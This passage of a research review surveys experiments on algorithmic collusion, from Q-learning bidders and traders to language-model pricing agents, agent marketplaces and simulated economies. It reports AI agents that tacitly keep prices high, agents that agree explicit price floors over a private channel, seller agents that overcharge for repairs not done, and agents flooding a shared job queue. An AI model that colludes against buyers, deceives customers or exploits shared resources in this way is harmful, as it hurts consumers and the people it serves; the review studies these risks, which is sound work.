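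The dispute bears on how stable such prices would be in practice. If sellers punished every otherwise profitable deviation, a better optimiser would have no reason to undercut them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that sellers leave profitable price cuts untried, which a firm with better software could exploit. However, their calculation holds the rival fixed, so it does not show where prices would end up if both firms upgraded. High prices also do not require punishment in theory, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed for a no-regret seller whose rival ignores its prices.

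### When learners bid

Auction rules can make coordination harder. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025) models public contracts that go to the lowest bidder. Each firm chooses between a fair bid, which depends on its strength in the market, and a higher, collusive one. If two equally strong firms compete for a contract worth 100, the fair bid is 50, and a collusive bid might be 60. Both earn more if both bid high, but if only one does, the other wins the contract with its fair bid, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

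Sadoune and colleagues trained several kinds of reinforcement learner on repeated versions of this game and found that the learners generally did not coordinate tacitly under the lowest-bid rule. When they did, the coordination depended heavily on self-reinforcing trends. This is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learners always drift towards collusion. But firms in the model have only two possible bids and cannot undercut each other slightly, so the model cannot be compared directly with the 15-price market.

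Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), compared how Q-learning bidders behave in two common auction formats. The bidders learned to bid well below the item's value to them in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

The difference comes from the best response to a low bid. Suppose an item is worth 1 to each of two bidders, bids rise in steps of 0.05 and the rival bids 0.20. In a first-price auction, the best response is 0.25, because a higher bid would only raise the price the bidder pays. Bids therefore stay low for a while after a round of experimentation, which gives the bidders a chance to coordinate on low bids again. In a second-price auction, the bidder pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so it has no reason to keep its bid close to its rival's.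 Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when bidders learned afterwards what the lowest winning bid would have been. With this information, a bidder can evaluate bids it did not make, as sellers could with the extra updating.

### Trading on private information

Traders with private information face a similar choice between competing hard and holding back. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed speculators in a financial market model with Q-learners. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper, describes the market as a repeated and more general version of the one in Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In Kyle's model, informed speculators place orders alongside noise traders, who trade for unrelated reasons. The price responds to total orders, so a large informed order reveals information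 and makes the trade less profitable.

Speculators who share the same information would earn more in total if each traded less. But each can gain at the others' expense by trading more aggressively, just as a seller can by undercutting its rivals. Dou and colleagues find that their Q-learners can still sustain, in two ways, profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication.

When there is little noise trading, the speculators use price-trigger strategies. They cannot see one another's orders, so they treat an unusually large price movement as a sign that one of them has traded too aggressively. The others then trade aggressively too, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only if noise rarely moves the price by as much as a cheating speculator would. Dou and colleagues add that the market must contain enough investors whose trades do not depend on the information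 in prices.

When there is a lot of noise, prices reveal too little for punishment to work, but a shared learning error produces a similar outcome. Suppose a cautious trade always earns 1, while an aggressive one earns either 6 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. A learner with a learning rate of 0.15 may start with the correct estimate of 1.5, but a single loss lowers it to 0.85 × 1.5 − 0.15 × 3, or about 0.83. The learner then switches to the cautious trade, so it never corrects its estimate of the aggressive one. A lucky run has no lasting effect, because the learner keeps making the aggressive trade and later results soon correct the estimate. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. If all the speculators make the same mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing.

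In a presentation to the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) labels the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both routes reduce liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, and make prices less informative. The loss of information can be large even when the traders gain little. In the standard Kyle model with N competing speculators who know an asset's value, the price reflects N/(N + 1) of the variation in that value. If two speculators acted as one, this share would fall from two thirds to one half, but their combined profit would rise by only about 6 per cent.

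In the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. The objection is strongest for over-pruning, where no speculator responds to the others. But the effect on prices is the same whatever the behaviour is called.

### Speculators that plan

An ordinary Q-learner reacts to the current state without predicting how its actions will change later states. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied speculators that plan ahead. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Dou, describes a market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited capacity to trade against mispricing.

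Suppose several speculators buy together and push an asset's price from 100 to 105. Feedback investors then buy and push it to 115, and the speculators sell to them at that price. The speculators profit from a bubble they created, and the price falls back as they sell. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price below the asset's value and then buying the asset back.

This kind of coordination is harder to sustain than a high price in a shop. Once the price reaches 115, each speculator does better by selling before the others than by selling with them as planned. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator refuses to join in and no large bubble forms, the others have little profit to withhold from that speculator.

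In the simulations, speculators with planning modules nevertheless found such strategies by trial and error, using a more elaborate form of price trigger. Where feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market considerably more fragile. The danger therefore depends on the other traders as well as on the programs, which have little to exploit in a market with few trend-followers. Goldstein adds that it is still unclear how such programs would fare against human traders, and that early theoretical work suggests humans may still have the advantage in many cases.

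## Experiments with language models that set prices

The Q-learning sellers in the last section needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, and their prices often fell when they faced an unfamiliar rival. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, starts with general knowledge about buying and selling and takes instructions in ordinary English, so a firm can put one in charge of prices in an afternoon.

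### Two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study experimentally whether such agents collude on their own.

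A separate agent running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, set each seller's price. In each of 300 periods, the agent received its instructions, the unit cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of past prices with its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that the rival was also a program, and they could communicate only through prices.

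Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the agent's prompt. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority. In the first, they also told the agent not to undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, compared with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the first prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price would typically sell more, and the agents said yes in all 20 trials.

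Neither prompt mentions cooperating with a rival, so a lawyer would find little to object to. Asking the model does not reveal the risk either, since GPT-4 answered that it would not lead a user into collusion. Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which in theory makes collusion harder. The average price hardly changed, but the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

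The same sensitivity appeared when the agents bid against each other in first-price auctions. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for those reminded that higher bids win more often.

### Why these agents need no long training

If sellers changed prices every five minutes, the language model's 300-period run would take 25 hours, while the Q-learners' run would take about eight years. The language model's developer has already trained it on text unrelated to this market. In a preliminary test with a single seller, GPT-4 earned 99 per cent of the maximum profit in almost every period after the first hundred.

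This weakens the objection that no firm would wait for a program to learn to collude, and makes it less likely that high prices depend on sellers having trained together. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent on the first prompt with one on the second, both charged more than the Nash price. The agent on the second prompt charged less than the other and earned more.

Newer models show the same tendency. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, charged 1.79 on average with the first prompt and had a profit gain of about 0.43.

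Another objection to the Q-learning results was that the sellers' high prices might not depend on real threats. To find out what kept GPT-4's prices up, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run, whereas sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Losing the original notes cannot explain both results, because the two changes moved prices in opposite directions. What an agent writes about price wars therefore affects its prices, though only by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup.

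The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. In runs with the first prompt, a rival's cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of only about 0.01 in the next period. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward and punishment scheme, but the response is mild compared with that of the Q-learners, which cut their own price from 1.78 to about 1.54 after a rival undercut them. The estimate for the language models averages over ordinary price movements, so it may understate their response to a large, deliberate cut.

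### Agents that act alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

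The price floors amount to an explicit cartel. The matching prices are harder to interpret because sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price if they were competing. Anthropic's account of the game also omits the price levels and the number of runs.

Anthropic attributes such results to the similarity of the agents. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, the software around it and the information it has received. If these are the same, agents tend to act alike even when they have many options, so a mistake made by one is likely to be made by many. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave their branch of the code the same name.

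Agents failed most dramatically when they had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Like the drivers on Pigou's short road, each agent ignored the delay it imposed on the rest. Dissimilar agents would have had the same incentive, so the agents' similarity may have worsened the congestion but not caused it.

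Similarity does not always help the agents collude. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might help agents agree on how to use something like the job queue, but sellers could use the same forum to fix prices.

Groups of agents can also fail to use information that their members hold. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were divided among individual members. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

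Some groups did divide up their work. When 45 agents with a shared forum searched open-source software for security flaws, they specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than the ones it tested, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

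### Sellers with different aims or information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ask whether collusion survives such variety. In their theoretical model, two sellers charge a high price until one of them undercuts and the other notices, after which both charge the Nash price forever. Let a seller's profit per period be C when both collude, D when it undercuts and N at the Nash price. Undercutting does not pay if the seller's discount factor is at least

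(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)),

where ρ is the probability that the rival notices the cut.

When both sellers in the last section's market charge 1.80, each earns a profit of 0.327. Undercutting raises a seller's profit to 0.364, and profit at the Nash price is 0.223. The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.26 if the rival always detects undercutting, and 0.78 if it detects it one time in ten. Collusion should therefore fail if either seller places no weight on future profit, and it becomes harder if one of them has little information about the other's prices.

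The experiments used the same market and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public. Each condition had ten runs, which ended after 1,000 periods or once prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods. Two agents told to value future profit settled at a price of 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the Nash price. Two agents told to ignore the future settled at the Nash price. When one agent was told to value future profit and the other to ignore it, they settled at 1.62. When both were told to value future profit but only one could see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58.

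These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect is smaller. A seller that ignores the future should undercut whenever that is profitable, so the pair with different aims should have ended at the Nash price instead of 10 per cent above it.

The case for fragility looks even weaker with a newer model. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. The pair with different aims charged 2.00, and the pair with unequal information charged 2.09. The differences lowered prices, but buyers still paid more than a monopolist would have charged. The lower prices may even have raised the sellers' profits. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn about 0.24 at 2.31 but about 0.33, close to the monopoly profit, at 2.00.

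Keppo and colleagues also conclude that additional sellers break up collusion. They report prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three DeepSeek agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they use the Nash price for two sellers, 1.47, as the competitive level throughout. The Nash price in this market falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so prices were 46, 23 and 15 per cent above the competitive level. The three agents' average price of 2.00 equals what a monopolist owning all three products would charge. Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

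When a DeepSeek agent faced a trained Q-learner, prices never settled, and the lower of the two final prices was only 2 to 8 per cent above the Nash price. When the DeepSeek agent faced a smaller version of itself, with 14 billion parameters, the pair took more than twice as long to settle but still reached a price of 1.78.

### Models from four developers

Firms may also buy their pricing software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four firms in the same kind of market and gave them the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. It tested eleven combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 periods. The agents could not communicate, and their prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods. With four firms, the Nash price is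 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models running the four firms | Profit gain | Price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
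| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT firms earned less than they would have at the Nash price because they charged too much and lost customers, so a low profit gain does not necessarily mean that firms are competing.

The opening prices illustrate the similarity that Anthropic describes. Every Gemini firm in every run started at 3.00, and every Claude firm at 2.50. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini firms, prices never moved from 3.00. Each firm was then earning about 0.034 per period, less than half the Nash profit, and any one of them could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00. The agents nevertheless described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium from which no firm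 had a reason to deviate.

Prices stayed high largely because the Gemini and Claude agents had stopped adjusting them. After the first 30 periods, Gemini firms lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude firms only 18 per cent, so threats of retaliation do not explain the high prices well.

The mixed markets had an average profit gain of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the uniform ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lee argues that the effect of mixing depends on which models are present. Gemini starts and stops at high prices, so its presence tends to raise the level at which a market's prices stop changing, whereas Claude follows lower-priced rivals down early on. This explanation is plausible, but none of the seven mixing effects is significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in the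 market with one of each model narrowly passes a second test. GPT's effect on stability is much clearer. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT firms settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

The firms that kept prices high did not earn the most. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 and the DeepSeek firms 1.79, but the DeepSeek firms' profit gain was 0.87 and the Gemini firms' was 0.59. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee finds the same order in the market with one firm using each model, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. The cheaper seller also earned more in Fish and colleagues' mixed pair.

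Lee's averages suggest that firms would not abandon the models that keep prices high, even if followers earn more. Suppose one software vendor supplies two of the firms, a second vendor supplies the other two, and each picks the model that earns its customers the most. If all four firms use Gemini, their profit gain is 0.72. A vendor that switches to Claude raises its own customers' gain to 0.95 and the other firms' to 0.88. After that, neither vendor can do better with any of the four models. This is the only equilibrium, and it is the most collusive market in the table. With 20 runs per market the averages are imprecise, so another set of runs might give a different answer.

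### How the firm connects the model

Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but all of Lee's agents received the same information in the same format. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) find in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this format matters too. In their main market, the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. Most conventional learning algorithms eventually reach that price.

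Language models that read the full price history and posted a price every period, as in Fish and colleagues' design, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents read only a summary of past results and chose a probability for each possible price once every 25 periods. Against copies of themselves, they moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a full list of rivals' prices makes a shared high price easy to see and maintain, whereas in the summary a failed attempt at a high price appears only as poor profit, so the agent shifts towards lower prices. The second design also needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm selling cheap goods might choose it to save money.

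When the two approaches competed, prices sometimes kept changing but stayed high. One agent posted a high price, and its rival, which could not see that price, learned from its own profits to charge slightly less. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, however, hiding one seller's prices from the other had lowered the price to 7 per cent above the Nash level. The two experiments differ in the demand they assume and in how agents choose prices, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

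Bichler and colleagues also tested whether a firm would gain by using a language model to set prices. The language model agents earned more than algorithms that learn only from their own profits, partly by undercutting those algorithms while they were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could work out what they would have earned at every other price.

### A market from the textbook

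Competition on anything other than price has had less attention. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several goods to produce instead of what to charge, and they divided the market between them. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply. This leaves buyers of each good with a single seller but also lowers production costs, so it is less clearly harmful than a high price for the same goods.

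Most of the evidence on prices comes from one small simulated market. Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues and Lee all use the same demand formula with nearly the same numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three different markets would be. Costs are fixed, demand changes little or not at all, and no new firm can enter to undercut the others. Unlike the simulated firms, real shops sell many products, run out of stock and have managers who may overrule a strange price.

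The models may also recognise this kind of market, because their training data probably includes decades of economics papers about it. In a test with a single seller, Keppo and colleagues hid the demand formula from their agent, yet it justified its price by "equating marginal revenue and marginal cost". They used unfamiliar numbers to check that the model could solve pricing problems without recalling a known answer, but used the standard numbers in the main experiments. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, which makes a remembered price less useful but leaves the game recognisable.

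It is unclear which way recognition would push the results. A model might behave like the rival sellers in textbooks, or it might become more cautious. An older Claude model stopped setting prices in two of Fish and colleagues' three single-seller trials, in one case writing that its advice could be used to manipulate prices. Later models will also train on papers and court cases about algorithmic collusion, and Fish and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the behaviour those documents describe.

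## Experiments with agent marketplaces and simulated economies

The pricing agents in the last section each set one price per period, and a formula represented their customers. In a real marketplace, a buyer also has to find a seller, ask whether it has what they want, and decide when to stop looking. If agents act for both buyers and sellers, the outcome depends on price, how well the agents search, and whether they can trust one another.

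### Ordering dinner through an agent

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where one agent acts for each customer and another for each business. In the restaurant version, a customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a catalogue, messages restaurants to ask about prices and amenities, receives order proposals and pays for one.

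A customer's utility is her value for the meal minus its price, but she gets the value only if the restaurant meets all her requirements. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. If the meal costs $20 on average, a restaurant that meets every requirement for $18 gives her a utility of 40 − 18 = 22. One that charges $15 but lacks the outdoor seating she required gives her −15. Welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities, and the benchmark is welfare when each customer buys from the cheapest restaurant that meets all her requirements. Restaurants' earnings don't count, so a customer who overpays by $2 lowers welfare by $2.

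When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the benchmark. The commercial models did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but they still beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored amenities.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but contacting more restaurants was not associated with better results.

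One likely reason is that agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's when hiring contractors, and even then it chose the third proposal only 13 per cent of the time. An agent with a long list is more likely to write to unsuitable restaurants, and one of those may answer first.

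The customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if all the offers are equally good, so these percentages alone do not measure harm. The greater concern is how sellers would respond. If agents don't compare offers, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its price. A restaurant that always answered first could raise its price from $20 to nearly $40 and still leave the customer better off than without a meal, although the agents knew the usual price and might refuse sooner. The simulated restaurants did not adapt from one order to the next, so the experiment cannot show whether sellers would exploit the habit. But every model had the habit, so a mix of models from different developers would not cancel it out. Some models were also easily misled by false claims in businesses' descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

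### Price wars and fake sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) uses two simulated markets to test whether agents can keep a market stable and protect people from fraud. The paper calls this "economic alignment".

In the first, called The Crash, five firms sell an identical good to an average of 30 customers a day for a year. Each unit costs 1, and each firm pays 2 a day in overhead and starts with 500 in cash. A firm that runs out of cash leaves permanently. Each customer compares one, three or all five firms, chosen at random, and buys from the cheapest.

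How much a firm gains by cutting its price depends largely on how many firms customers compare. Suppose all five firms charge 2. Leaving aside a tax on cash, each sells six units a day and earns 6 × (2 − 1) − 2 = 4. If customers compare three firms, a firm that cuts its price to 1.95 wins every customer who sees its price, which is three in five. It sells 18 units and earns 18 × 0.95 − 2 = 15.10, while each of the others sells three units and earns 1. If customers compare all five, the cheapest firm sells all 30 units and the others each lose 2 a day. If each customer looks at only one firm, a price cut attracts no extra customers.

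Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, for a total of 15 firms per model. When customers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, and the average price ended at 3.42 times cost because the survivors had little competition left. With GPT-5.4, 10 firms failed and the price reached 3.69 times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms failed and the price was 1.94 times cost.

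The researchers then told some firms to hold their price above cost whatever their rivals did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, only one in 15 failed. The instruction was less reliable when only some firms had it. When three firms had it, GPT-5.4's bankruptcy rate was above 80 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when none did. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even if every firm had the instruction. The calculation above explains why more comparison makes markets less stable, a result Karten and colleagues call counterintuitive. Unless prices match exactly, one firm gets all the customers and the others cannot cover their overhead.

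These agents undercut one another, whereas most of the language models in the last section kept prices high. Unlike the firms in that section, the firms here sell identical goods and pay overhead. They also see only three days of their own history, while Fish and colleagues' agents saw up to 100 periods. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time to find out which of them affect pricing.

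The second market, The Lemon Market, is named after George Akerlof's argument that good cars can disappear from the market because buyers cannot judge quality. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest principal controls up to nine of the seller accounts, advertises poor cars as better ones and replaces an account when its ratings fall too low.

Buyers avoided most of the fraud. When nine of the twelve accounts were dishonest, those accounts took only 10 to 17 per cent of revenue. But each mistake was expensive. A car in mint condition is worth 50,000 and sells for at least 42,500, so an honest purchase gains the buyer at most 7,500. Paying 42,500 for a poor car worth 5,000 loses the buyer 37,500, five times as much. Buyers also made fewer bids when more accounts were dishonest, about six a round with nine such accounts compared with ten with three, though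 this may partly reflect the smaller number of honest sellers. With six dishonest accounts, telling buyers to check listings more sceptically cut those accounts' share of revenue by about 30 per cent.

### A score for economic alignment

Karten and colleagues combine the results from both markets into an Economic Alignment Score:

¼ · [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p].

In the first term, stability, b is the bankruptcy rate and v is price volatility. In the second, integrity, d is the rate at which buyers detect the dishonest seller and f is the rate of deceptive purchases. The third, m, is the market's survival rate, which the paper uses to measure welfare, and p is the agents' profit. All of these range from 0 to 1.

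The formula does not measure the prices customers pay. A cartel of five firms that charged three times cost every day would get full marks for stability and survival and a high mark for profit. A high score in The Crash could therefore indicate the kind of collusion that the experiments in the last section were designed to detect.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, to do well in these markets. The model played many simulated episodes, and training made the choices that led to good outcomes more likely. The other participants were copies of the untrained model, and the markets became harder as the trained model improved. In The Crash, the trained model's stability score rose from 0.39 to between 0.62 and 0.64, and its price settled near 2. The share of ordinary rivals that survived rose from 0 to 68 per cent.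 This makes sense, because a firm that stays at 2 and never responds to price cuts lets others profit by charging slightly less.

In The Lemon Market, the detection rate rose only from 88 to 92 per cent. The small model's overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Hermes 3 405B came second with 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. The small model had trained in the same two markets used for the score, so its lead does not show that it would do well in others. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it against agents that keep adapting.

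They also conclude that economic alignment is unrelated to general capability. Their evidence is that larger models did not consistently score higher. Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.35, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.28 and Hermes 4 405B scored 0.18. But size is a poor measure of capability, since newer small models often outperform older large ones. A direct test would compare the scores with the models' results on general benchmarks. Even then, with 20 models, a correlation below about 0.44 would not be statistically significant.

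The most informative comparison is between the two Hermes models. They are the same size, yet one scored four times as high as the other, so something besides size must matter. The score also averages behaviours that probably relate to capability in different ways. Better models are likely to be able to recognise a fraudulent listing, but one line in a prompt can change whether a model refuses to follow a rival's price cut.

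### Sellers who know more than their customers

Car owners often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether a garage did the repair they paid for. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for them with four sellers and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the sellers know which. A big repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while a small repair costs 2 and fixes only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. Customers can also stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

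In a single round with no rules against cheating, sellers told to maximise their own payoff planned to do the small repair every time and charge for the big one, at a price of about 7. A customer's expected payoff was therefore about −2 (half of 10, minus 7), and no customers came.

When the same group played 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers came, but the sellers kept cheating almost every time. In the version where customers could recognise each seller from earlier rounds, they paid 4.11 on average. A visit created 5 − 2 = 3 in total value, more than the 1.6 from staying away, but the seller kept 2.11 of it and the customer got 0.89. Over the 16 rounds, the four customers earned a total of 55, nearly half less than the 102 they would have received by staying away. The sellers earned 100, so total welfare still rose by about half.

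Customers earned more when they could not tell the sellers apart, 160 in total. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation hurt customers in this case, but chance differences in the mix of problems could account for much of the apparent effect. Sellers cheated just as often without reputation and charged 3.95, so a visit should have given a customer about 1.05, still less than the customer would have earned by staying away. Customers could have earned 160 only if about 70 per cent of their problems were small, instead of the expected half. Chance could also help explain why the effect reversed for sellers with no stated objective, whose customers earned 184 with reputation and 103 without.

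The sellers' instructions had a much clearer effect. Sellers told to care only about fairness gave an inadequate repair to fewer than 5 per cent of customers with big problems. They even earned more than selfish sellers, 0.85 per round compared with 0.54, in markets where sellers had to charge for the repair they actually did and customers could not recognise individual sellers. However, all four sellers in a market had the same instruction, so this does not show that one fair seller would earn more than three selfish rivals.

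Trade was also more concentrated than in an earlier laboratory experiment with people. When sellers had no stated objective and no reputation, each active seller served about three of the four customers, compared with 1.5 among people. Four copies of one model that see the same prices tend to choose the same seller.

### Agents that trade real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

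Three other markets ran in parallel for comparison. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The median price was $12, and the same item sold for an average of $2.68 more if the seller had Opus and $2.45 less if the buyer did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

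These price advantages largely cancel if everybody upgrades. A seller who switches to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and a buyer who switches lowers it by $2.45, so if both switch, the price rises by only 23 cents. Each still has a reason to pay for the better model whatever the other does. The extra deals Opus users made could be additional trade, or they could be deals taken from Haiku users. The real market, where everyone had Opus, closed 186 deals, slightly below the average of 196 across all four markets, so there is no sign that better agents increased trade overall.

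The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and Anthropic was testing its own products. Unexpectedly, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic accounted for asking prices. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, small changes in wording had large effects on prices, though those agents faced the same rival for 300 periods.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their owners rather than to how they traded. It again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

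### Economies that learn from scratch

In these markets, the designers decided in advance which agents would buy and which would sell. Some researchers have simulated whole economies in which agents also choose what to produce and how much to work.

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues put reinforcement learners in a landscape of apples and bananas. The agents began by acting at random and learned to gather fruit, eat it and eventually barter. When the researchers made one fruit scarcer, its price in terms of the other rose, as textbooks predict. Prices also differed between regions when scarcity did, and some agents learned to carry fruit from regions where it was cheap to regions where it was expensive.

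These agents were not trained on economics texts, so they could not have learned to trade by copying such texts. But the researchers gave the agents actions for making offers, and changing those actions or the rewards could prevent trade from emerging.

*The AI Economist*, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues published in 2020, added a government to a simulated economy. Workers gather materials, trade them and build houses, while a planner learns to set income taxes that maximise equality multiplied by productivity. The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

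The workers learned to avoid some of the tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 50 earned in a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. Someone who earns 50 in each of two years pays 40 in total, but someone who earns 100 in one year and nothing in the next pays 25. A tax system can therefore look better than it is if workers have not yet learned to avoid it.

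### Checking for an equilibrium

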